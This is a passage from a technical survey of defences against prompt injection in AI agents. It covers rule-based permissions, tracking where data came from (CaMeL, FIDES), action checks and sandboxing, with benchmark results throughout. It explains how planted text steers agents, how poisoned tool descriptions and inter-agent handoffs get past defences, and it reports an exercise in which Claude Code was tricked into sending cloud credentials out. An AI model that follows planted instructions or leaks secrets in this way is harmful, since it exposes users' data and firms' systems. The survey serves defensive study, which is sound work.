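Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of these attacks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may lead the update step to loosen them. The solver flags any loosening, but someone still has to refuse it. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed for Progent, including one that told the rule writer to allow more tools, and found only a marginal increase in attack success. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) had more success with a later set of attacks that other researchers had optimized against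 Progent, 10% to 12% of which succeeded. The smaller GPT-4o mini wrote the rules in that test, which may explain part of the difference.

### ToolFence: a source for each argument

ToolFence adds a condition on where each sensitive value must come from. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each one names a tool, the stage of the task at which the agent may use it and, for calls that change something, how many times. It also puts every argument into one of three groups:

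- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool during this session.
- The agent may choose the value freely, because it carries no authority.

For the hotel's quote, the agent would have permission to send one message, and only to the address in the email field of the hotel's customer record. The harness would refuse the address in the lead because it comes from the wrong source. It would also refuse an identical second email because the agent would already have used the permission. Some systems build their whole design around where data comes from, but ToolFence checks this only for the arguments of each call.

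If the agent needs a tool that the plan omitted, a reviewing model receives the user's request and a description of the missing permission, but not the argument values. It might assess whether the task justifies a payment to a recipient the user named. If it approves the permission, the agent must propose the call again, and fixed software checks the values.

The table gives results for Qwen3-Max. Task completion is for cases without an attack.

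| Benchmark | Type of attack | Attack success without and with ToolFence | Tasks completed without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool results | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | Instructions in tool results and stored memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

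Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on ASB with parts of the system removed one at a time. Removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%, which is good evidence that the protection comes largely from checking argument values and not from choosing tools.

Another test of ToolFence added conditions step by step and measured how many unauthorized calls still got through. In the banking tasks, checking the tool alone let through 89%, and adding the argument's source lowered this only to 85%. Limiting calls by task stage and number of uses then brought it down to 6%. But the researchers had themselves added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test set, so the large drops at the end show that ToolFence catches those violations, not that they are the most common ones in practice.

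All the calls that still got through came from one task, in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepted the number because it treats the user's request as a trusted source. If a salesperson copies a false address from a fraudulent email into a request, the sales agent's rules will accept it for the same reason.

### ActGuard: the expected next tool as a warning

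A complete plan made at the start is a poor guide to what an agent will need. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared such plans with predictions made one step ahead. Without an attack, the full plans were reliable in 10% to 16% of cases, depending on the model, and the one-step predictions in 59% to 72%. Even one-step predictions are wrong too often to serve as an allowlist, so ActGuard uses them only to decide how to examine a call.

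Each time the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools that it will probably need next. If its next call uses a different tool, ActGuard looks for the cause in earlier tool results by hiding one passage at a time and measuring how much less likely the unexpected tool becomes, relative to the expected one. A call to an expected tool may still be unsafe, so ActGuard searches the earlier results for the text that supplied its arguments.

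In both cases, a verifying model checks the passages it receives for planted instructions. If it finds any, ActGuard hides those passages and has the agent choose again. An unexpected tool triggers this check instead of an automatic refusal, so a legitimate change of plan can go ahead.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks than AgentDojo's, in which third parties sometimes give instructions that the agent should follow. With GPT-4o mini, the defence reduced attack success from 51.1% to 2.1%, and the agent completed 48.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 46.7% without it. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 33.9% to 0.4%, and task completion again stayed about the same.

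When the system no longer searched for the source of arguments, attack success in one part of AgentDyn rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. ToolFence lost a similar amount of protection when Li and colleagues removed its argument checks, even though the two systems work very differently.

This flexibility carries a risk because a model makes the final decision after reading text that an attacker may have written. Wang and colleagues tried planting instructions aimed at the verifier and repeating the planted text many times. Neither raised attack success. But they designed these two attacks themselves, rather than running a search that learns from failed attempts, as Nasr and colleagues did against filters. ActGuard also roughly doubled the time per task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 54 to 106 seconds.

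### SPILLWAY: approving the recipient separately

SPILLWAY removes suspicious text before the model reads it, but does not rely on that step to decide where a message or payment may go. That decision uses the structure of tool results. An email arrives with a labelled sender field and a payment record with a labelled account field, whereas attackers usually plant instructions in free text such as the body. The check has these steps:

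1. Software records the addresses, accounts and other identities that read-only tools return in labelled fields.
2. When the agent proposes a call that would have an effect, the software finds any target that appeared in tool results but not in the user's request.
3. It admits the call if every such target is on the record and none also appears in free text. Some fixed rules cover targets that the user described indirectly.
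4. A local model may restore some refused calls, but not if the target was in text that the cleaning step removed.

A stricter rule applies to calls that give a person access to a workspace or channel. The user must have named that person, and no model can reverse a refusal.

The cleaning and the local model work better together. When Lim and colleagues switched off the cleaning and kept the local model, it approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. With cleaning on, the system removed the text containing the account number, so the transfer never reached the model for approval.

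Lim and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. SPILLWAY reduced average attack success from 30.5% to zero (0 of 2,847 attacked cases). The agents completed 52.2% of harmless tasks with SPILLWAY, compared with 54.0% without it. Under attack, they completed more tasks with SPILLWAY (47.4%) than without it (41.7%), because the cleaning often removed text that would have distracted them.

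One of the cleaning rules looks for the exact markers that AgentDojo's standard attack uses, which would inflate any result that depended on cleaning. The target check's result doesn't depend on it, since the check still stopped every attack with the cleaning and the local model switched off, on the one model tested that way. On average, 0.6% of attacks from PISmith, the trained attacker, succeeded. But PISmith's attack texts came from a fixed release, so none were tailored to SPILLWAY.

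SPILLWAY's main assumption, that attackers write only free text, fails for a public form. A stranger fills in every field of the furniture firm's form, including the email address. If the software trusted that field, it would treat the stranger's address as a legitimate recipient. Lim and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker's own address appeared as an email's sender, but only one worked without a defence, so the test shows little. The firm could remove the problem by taking trusted addresses only from its customer records, never from new leads.

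### Whose permissions the agent uses

The service that receives a call separately checks the request's credentials to determine whether to allow the call. This check still protects the firm if the harness has a bad rule or none.

If the sales agent uses one shared account for all salespeople, that account needs every right that any of them needs. A trainee's request, or text planted in a lead, could then reach records that the trainee has no right to open. Running the agent with the rights of the person who asked avoids this, but planted text can still exploit whatever rights that person has. In the ServiceNow demonstration, planted text could get the agent to copy a confidential ticket because an administrator had started the conversation.

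It is safest to run a call only if the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task's rules all permit it. Some tasks start without a user's request. If a new lead triggers the agent automatically, for example, the firm could create a separate account that can read new leads and save drafts but not open customer records.

Progent lets an organization, a developer and a user each add a layer of rules. Rules in a higher layer override those below, whether they allow or refuse a tool call. So if the organization allows the email tool without conditions, the task's own rule about recipients never applies.

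Many agents can start with read-only access and get write access only when a task requires it. Progent's AgentDojo test allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, because agents need them to plan. Reading still carries some risk, since it brings private data and more outside text into the context, and a web page request can send data out. ToolFence therefore lets some local reads skip review only if their arguments come from the user.

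Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy. In the Drift theft, the attackers used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Tokens that expired within an hour would have been much less useful to them, provided the vendor kept the renewal credential out of their reach. Expiry does little against planted instructions, because the agent follows them while its credentials are valid.

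A firm can limit outside tools by connecting only to MCP servers on an approved list. Approval should cover the tools' descriptions and arguments as well as the server's address. ToolFence shows the agent the descriptions that outside providers supply, but its rule writer and checking software use only a fixed, reviewed version. A poisoned description may still lead the agent to propose a bad call, but it can't create permission for that call. Progent's rule writer also reads the tool definitions, but its threat model covers only attacks that alter the data tools return.

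An approved server can still deliver text written by an outsider. Many firms would put Sentry on their allowlists, and the false error reports in Tenet's attack came through Sentry's ordinary service.

### What narrow rules cost

Rules work best when the user's request already contains what the agent needs to know. Wang and colleagues tested several defences with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo and the more open-ended AgentDyn. The task completion figures in the table are for cases without an attack.

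| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| Tool Filter | 62.9% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Progent | 60.8% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| ActGuard | 68.0% | 0.4% | 48.3% | 2.1% |

Tool Filter and Progent barely reduced task completion on AgentDojo, but with either defense the agent failed almost every task on AgentDyn, so their low attack success rates there are weak evidence that they stop attacks. Developers of a competing system ran these tests and may not have found Progent's best settings. ActGuard also reduced task completion with at least one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On AgentDyn, it lowered that model's attack success rate from 5.4% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70% to 60%.

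An agent can still do open-ended work under a strict check. On AgentDyn, no attack reached an attacker's target when SPILLWAY was used, and the agent completed an average of 44.8% of tasks under attack. But Lim and colleagues first had to declare what each tool does and which of its arguments are targets, and to add rules for particular applications. A SaaS vendor could do this once for its own tools and supply the result to every customer, but a firm that connects many outside tools would have to do more of it itself.

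Granting missing permissions during a task also helps. When Li and colleagues stopped ToolFence from doing this, task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence, and attack success hardly changed.

A person or a model has to write these rules, and some models do it better than others. With no approvals allowed, ClawGuard reduced GPT-5.4's task completion by about 8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 22%. Zhao and colleagues think that stronger models write more precise rules. In Lim and colleagues' test of Progent, each model wrote its own rules. On the workplace chat tasks, GPT-4o mini's completion rate fell from 76% to 67%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B's fell from 62% to 19%. A vendor that uses a small model to write the rules may therefore lose more money from unfinished work than it saves.

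A model that grants permissions can also mistakenly grant ones that help an attacker. In the AgentLAB attacks, planted text spread over several records made a harmful action look like a necessary step, and ToolFence's reviewer sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. This partly explains why 29.4% of those attacks still succeeded. The usual alternative is to have a person make these decisions.

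Even a correct rule about tools and recipients doesn't restrict what the agent writes in the message. If the sales agent answers a lead at the address the stranger gave, it is using the right tool and writing to the right person, but text planted in the lead may have caused it to include another customer's prices. The harness would have to track where the prices came from to block that email.

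## Deciding actions by where the data came from

To block that email, the firm's software must detect that another customer's prices went into it. The finished tool call doesn't show this, so several designs record where each piece of data came from and use that record to decide what the agent may do. These designs are built on the assumption that planted text will sometimes steer the model, and they limit what can happen when it does.

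### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes work between them.

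If a salesperson asks for a summary of the newest lead, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the lead. The controller stores the text under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. When the privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the output as `$VAR2` and displays it to the salesperson. Planted text can corrupt the summary, but the model that can send email never receives that text. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only when the output is a choice from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it is on the list.

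Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also trusts all user input, including text that someone has tricked the user into pasting.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out another flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows a correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

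### CaMeL turns the request into a program

The same researchers built CaMeL to close this gap. It keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter that tracks every value through the task (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Suppose a salesperson asks the sales agent to send the company in the newest lead its current prices, and types in the address to reply to. The program might look like this:

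```
lead = get_newest_lead()
company = quarantined_model("Which company is this?", lead)
prices = get_customer_prices(company)
send_email(to="buyer@example.com", body=prices)
```

CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program in a restricted version of Python. It has seen the request and the tool descriptions, but no outside text.
2. The interpreter runs the program line by line. The values stay in its memory, where the privileged model can't read them.
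3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `company` and `prices` both carry the lead's.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with the policy for that tool. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities carried the right to use a file.

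*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. Unlike any protection a filter or trained model can offer, this guarantee holds no matter how persuasive the planted text is.

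### How labels combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for agents. Every value has a label with two parts: whether it is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the set of people who may read it. If software or a model derives z from x and y, then:

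trust(z) = T if trust(x) = trust(y) = T, and U otherwise

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A derived value takes the lowest trust and the highest secrecy of its inputs. This combination is called a join. For a value z derived from x and y, it is written ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ℓ is a value's trust and secrecy label. Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a model used, the cautious choice is to treat its output as derived from all of them.

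Two rules then decide whether a call may run. For an action with consequences, the decision to call the tool and its arguments must be trusted. For a call that sends data out, every recipient must be a permitted reader:

recipients ⊆ readers(data sent)

A firm can relax the trust rule for particular arguments. It might insist on a trusted recipient, for example, but accept untrusted text in the body of the message. The furniture firm's labels could look like this:

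| Value | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The salesperson's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The hotel's prices | Trusted | Staff, the hotel |
| A supplier's brochure | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The stranger's lead | Untrusted | Staff, the stranger |
| A quote made from the hotel's prices and the brochure | Untrusted | Staff, the hotel |
| A reply made from the lead and the hotel's prices | Untrusted | Staff |

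Suppose the salesperson asks the agent to email the hotel its quote and include a chair's measurements from the brochure. The decision to send comes from the salesperson and the address comes from the hotel's verified record, so both are trusted. The hotel is also permitted to read the quote, so the harness allows the call.

Suppose the stranger has typed the hotel's name into the public form and the agent runs the four-line program above. It looks up the hotel's prices and prepares to send them to the stranger. The call satisfies the trust rule because the salesperson typed the address. But only staff may read a value derived from both the lead and the hotel's prices, so the harness blocks it. Neither a filter nor a fixed plan would have stopped this theft, because the lead didn't need to contain an instruction and the plan was exactly what the salesperson asked for.

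The rule would also refuse a real buyer at the hotel who wrote from an address not in the record. The salesperson would then have to approve the message or update the record.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The labels control where data goes and which actions it can cause, but they don't ensure that the data is true. If the brochure gives the wrong measurements, a permitted call can still send the hotel a wrong quote. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

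Summaries have the same weakness. Costa and colleagues note that one email in a batch could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then pass on. A firm could prevent this by requiring the message text to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of outside text.

Wrong labels are more dangerous because they defeat the check. If the furniture firm labels everything on its shared drive as trusted, a supplier's brochure saved there can influence actions as if an employee had written it. CaMeL and FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so neither system protects against poisoned tool descriptions.

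Labels on values also miss what someone can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent sends one reply to customers who owe money and another to those who don't, the choice of reply reveals the debt even if the message contains no account data. Costa and colleagues guarantee only "explicit secrecy", which covers data that moves directly from one place to another. A stronger guarantee would essentially forbid the agent, once it had read a secret, from doing anything an outsider could observe.

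CaMeL's interpreter has a related gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues report other researchers' finding that a value can remain labelled as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. Better tracking could repair this implementation fault, but until then the software provides less protection than it was designed to.

### FIDES plans one step at a time

CaMeL has to write its whole program before it receives any results. FIDES chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and hides only the parts of a result that would lower the trust level of its context. If a customer record contains a verified address and an outsider's comment, the planning model receives the address and a variable name in place of the comment.

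The planning model can read a variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the harness blocks later calls that require a trusted decision. The planning model can also ask a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let it influence an action.

For example, the salesperson might ask the agent to book a showroom visit if the newest lead requests one. The agent uses the quarantined model to check the lead for such a request and receives only "yes". The quarantined model then extracts the date and name, and the agent puts them in a calendar entry without reading them. A stranger could still cause a false booking, but couldn't turn that "yes" into an order to email the customer list.

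Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, each with the policy checks on and off. The table shows task completion averaged over the benchmark's four environments and excludes attacks that AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successful.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 42% |
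| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack on both agents, so the main benefit of hiding text was that FIDES could finish more tasks under the same rules. With the stronger model o1, its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. But the test assumed nearly ideal labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A firm doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

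In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons with an undefended agent exaggerate how much these systems limit agents, because undefended agents usually need a person's approval before any consequential action. They measured the share of tasks that agents using o3-mini could finish without any approvals. An ordinary agent that had to ask every time finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. PRUDENTIA is built on FIDES but gives the planning model the labels and policies in advance, so the model can avoid opening a variable that would block its next step.

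### What CaMeL costs in finished work

The CaMeL researchers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In an outside test, *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of the released code, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. However, the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 under SecureClaw's own defence.

Stronger models lose less of their ability to complete tasks when they run CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. They compared agents without CaMeL, agents that each ran CaMeL, and an extended version called multi-CaMeL. The row for Claude Fable 5 counts task completion only on the 45 tasks it didn't refuse.

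| Model | Attack success without and with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%, 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%, 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%, 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1%, 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

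CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate on this benchmark by 13 percentage points and brought no measurable security benefit, because the model resisted every attack without it. A vendor using such a model would be accepting that loss for protection against stronger attacks than these. The loss also varies with the tasks. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced Fable 5's completion rate from 88.4% to 67.0% and GPT-5.5's only from 87.5% to 82.1%.

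All of these runs had CaMeL's security policies switched off, so they measure only how much fixing the plan in advance reduces task completion. A firm that also enforced rules about readers and recipients would probably see some more tasks fail.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited a handoff between agents. A coordinating agent placed text derived from a web page inside its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treated those instructions as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and wrote it into the plan. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the label recording where the text came from was lost in the handoff. ServiceNow's agents, which had no such labels, had a similar problem when one passed a planted instruction to another with more powerful tools.

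Multi-CaMeL uses two channels for each handoff between agents. One carries instructions, which the interpreter rejects if they depend on any tool result, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. No attack succeeded against Multi-CaMeL.

### When the next step depends on the text

Most of the unfinished tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Benchmarks can understate how often this would happen in real work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of the 97 in a broader group, where the right calls or the right answer depend on data the planner must see.

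Every task in AgentDyn requires replanning, and CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main test. Without a defence, three of those models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weak evidence that it is secure because it completed no tasks.

A CaMeL program can include branches for situations the privileged model foresees. The furniture firm's agent could have one branch for leads that want a quote and another for leads that want a showroom visit. It couldn't handle unexpected requests, which may be the ones a salesperson most wants help with.

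### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six approaches, which a developer can combine. The examples here apply them to the furniture firm.

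| Pattern | Example | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through tool results, but a user's own text can affect the choice |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any leads | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each lead and may answer only "customer" or "not a customer" | Put its own lead in the wrong group |
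| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads the lead without tools | Distort the text that the reading model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Distort values inside the program |
| Context minimization | Software turns a visitor's question into a database query, then deletes the question before the model writes the answer | Affect the query |

The simplest patterns are the most secure and the least flexible. A support assistant that only sends people to the right settings page could use an action selector and lose little. The sales agent would need to combine several patterns, perhaps map-reduce to sort the leads and a fixed plan for the replies.

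Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help if its permitted steps can be combined to do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to using only search and move commands. Both are harmless in ordinary use, but planted text could supply arguments that make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### Separating what prompted an action from what permits it

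Several 2026 systems let untrusted text suggest actions but not authorize them. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents one called SARA. Suppose the salesperson asks the agent to find the hotel's latest invoice and send it to the hotel. The agent can get the invoice's file number only from a search result, so it has to use outside data. If the same result contains a request to copy the invoice to another address, following that request would go beyond what the salesperson authorized.

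SARA runs between the agent and its tools. A separate model checks each tool result for text that suggests an action, and records the suggestion without deciding whether it is malicious. Once a result contains such text, SARA reviews every later call that would have an outside effect. The tool, the sequence of steps and the arguments must all be supported by the user's request or by the results of calls that SARA authorized earlier. An address that first appeared in a suggestion doesn't become acceptable just because it turns up again later in the agent's history, since otherwise an attacker's value could be accepted after passing through a few ordinary steps.

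In the four main tests, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed a competitive share of its tasks. SARA can therefore handle open-ended work that CaMeL can't, but it depends on language models' judgments about what the request supports, so it lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

*APEX* (2026) addresses harmless steps that combine to cause harm. Before the agent reads any outside content, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and how the agent may arrive at each argument. For the hotel's quote, the contract might require the address to come from the customer record and the price to be calculated from the price list. The contract leaves the order of steps open.

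When the agent proposes an action, APEX works backwards through the contract and tries to reconstruct every argument from logged tool results. If it can't, it refuses the call. The file assistant's move to a public drive should fail this check even though both commands are permitted, because nothing in the user's task leads to that destination. APEX also replaces selected pieces of untrusted text with unique markers that no legitimate step would carry into an action. If a marker appears in an argument, the agent has used information the task didn't call for.

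No attack succeeded on five of the six benchmarks, which included attacks made from combined steps, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. APEX can prove that it blocks unauthorized effects only if the contract matches what the user meant, the logs are accurate, and a model chooses correctly whenever several values fit the contract. The proof does not cover harm from permitted content. For example, if the user asks for a reply based on an email thread that an attacker partly wrote, the attacker can influence what the reply says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had identified the same gap a year earlier. The newer systems can check actions in more open-ended tasks, but none of them can verify that permitted content is true.

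### Policies, computation and products

Somebody has to supply the labels and policies. The CaMeL researchers acknowledge that users must write and update security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that asking this of ordinary users makes him "deeply nervous". To test FIDES, Costa and colleagues had to wrap AgentDojo's tools in software that labelled each field the tools returned. A SaaS vendor could label its own tools in the same way, but it may not know who can write to each field returned by a tool that a customer connects through MCP. APEX requires only a single registration of each tool's inputs, outputs and effects.

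CaMeL also requires the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it never receives. Plans get much longer in less orderly settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer's screen, and the average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo. A smaller, cheaper model can do some of the extra computation, since extracting a name or a date is easier than planning. If the firm runs that smaller model itself, the planning model's supplier never sees the customer data in tool results.

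At least one company, ConductorOne, describes using these ideas in a product, in which agents approve and deny employees' requests for access to business systems. The company explains in *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* that two models weren't enough for this. It uses several agents with different levels of clearance, classifies their input strictly, and separates them so that a compromised agent can't reach the important controls. Access requests suit this design well because the possible outcomes are few and known in advance.

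## Running agent code in a restricted environment

A harness can check a payment because the tool call names a recipient and an amount. When an agent runs code, the tool call contains a whole program. The harness can't reliably predict everything the program will do, so vendors run it in a sandbox.

Agents run code mainly because a calculation is more exact than a model's own answer. In an example from the security company BeyondTrust (2026), a user uploads a spreadsheet to a chatbot and asks for statistics, and the chatbot writes a short Python program to calculate them. Code can also handle files too large for a model's context. Amazon Web Services' *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* mentions gigabytes of stored data.

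### What a sandbox has to restrict

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why checking commands isn't enough. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see or control the programs that the command then starts, so an attacker can reach a forbidden program through an approved one. The operating system can apply the same limits to all of these programs, however they started.

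For the furniture firm's quoting script, the limits might look like this:

| Limit on | What the quoting script gets | What could happen without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The price list, and one temporary folder to write in | The script reads other customers' files or alters other programs |
| Processes | Only the programs it starts itself | It interferes with the harness or with security software |
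| Network | No access | It sends data out or downloads an attacker's program |
| Credentials | None | It uses the firm's access to other services |
| Time | One minute | It keeps running after the agent has finished the task |
| Memory, processor and disk | A fixed share | It slows down or crashes the service for other customers |

The time limit should cover the sandbox as well as the script. NVIDIA warns that a long-lived sandbox collects old credentials, downloaded programs and files from earlier work, all of which an attacker could use. It suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly. AWS's *Resource and session management*, written while AgentCore was in preview, describes sessions that end automatically after 15 minutes by default.

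### Four kinds of sandbox

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs open files, start other programs and use the network by sending it requests called system calls.

| Kind | How it works | What a break-out would require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The host's kernel refuses system calls that a set of rules doesn't allow | A flaw in the host's kernel, or a gap in the rules | Claude Code on a user's computer |
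| Container | The host's kernel gives a group of programs a separate view of files, processes and the network | A flaw in the host's kernel, or a container with too much access | Docker |
| Intercepted system calls | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles the code's system calls | A flaw in the second kernel, and usually another in the host's defences | gVisor, which runs code for Anthropic's claude.ai |
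| Small virtual machine | The code has its own kernel on simulated hardware | A flaw in the software that simulates the hardware or separates it from the host | Firecracker, which runs code for Amazon's AgentCore |

NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine because agents run arbitrary code by design, and in a sandbox that shares the host's kernel, that code can attack the kernel directly. It considers gVisor better than sharing the kernel but possibly weaker than full virtualization. Virtual machines take longer to start and use more memory, but NVIDIA says the extra time is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

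The kind of sandbox may matter less in practice than the software a vendor adds to it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that gVisor and the virtual machine software had been dependable, but a network proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Willison (2026) praised the article's detail and complained that most sandbox products come with too little documentation for him to know how far to trust them.

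Stronger isolation also makes a product harder to run. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, so any startup failure in the machine made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

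### Why file and network limits need each other

Suppose the quoting script can't use the network but can write anywhere on the machine. Planted text could get the agent to write a script that changes a file another program runs automatically. That program may have network access, so the attacker has escaped the sandbox without attacking the kernel. If writes are restricted instead but the network is open, a script that can read every file can send the files to any address.

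Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes this argument for enforcing both limits. NVIDIA makes both mandatory, so the agent can connect only to known-good addresses and write only inside its working folder. NVIDIA recommends but doesn't require blocking reads outside that folder, partly because the sandbox often needs some of those files to reproduce a developer's setup.

### Keeping secrets outside

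Restricting file access may still leave passwords and access tokens within the agent's reach, since developers often keep them in the working folder or in settings that every new program inherits. NVIDIA advises starting the sandbox with no credentials and supplying only those the task needs. Ideally, a separate broker issues short-lived tokens through a mechanism the agent can't read directly.

The web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this for GitHub, where many developers store their code:

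1. The program inside the sandbox sends its request to a proxy outside, using a credential that works only with that proxy.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request. For example, it checks that the agent is changing only the branch of the code that the user chose.
3. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

Planted text can still misuse the access that the proxy allows during the session, but it can't steal the token for use elsewhere.

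An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why protecting secrets shouldn't be left to the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the defences around the model had no basis for treating it as planted text. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the theft.

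### Why configuration files need write protection

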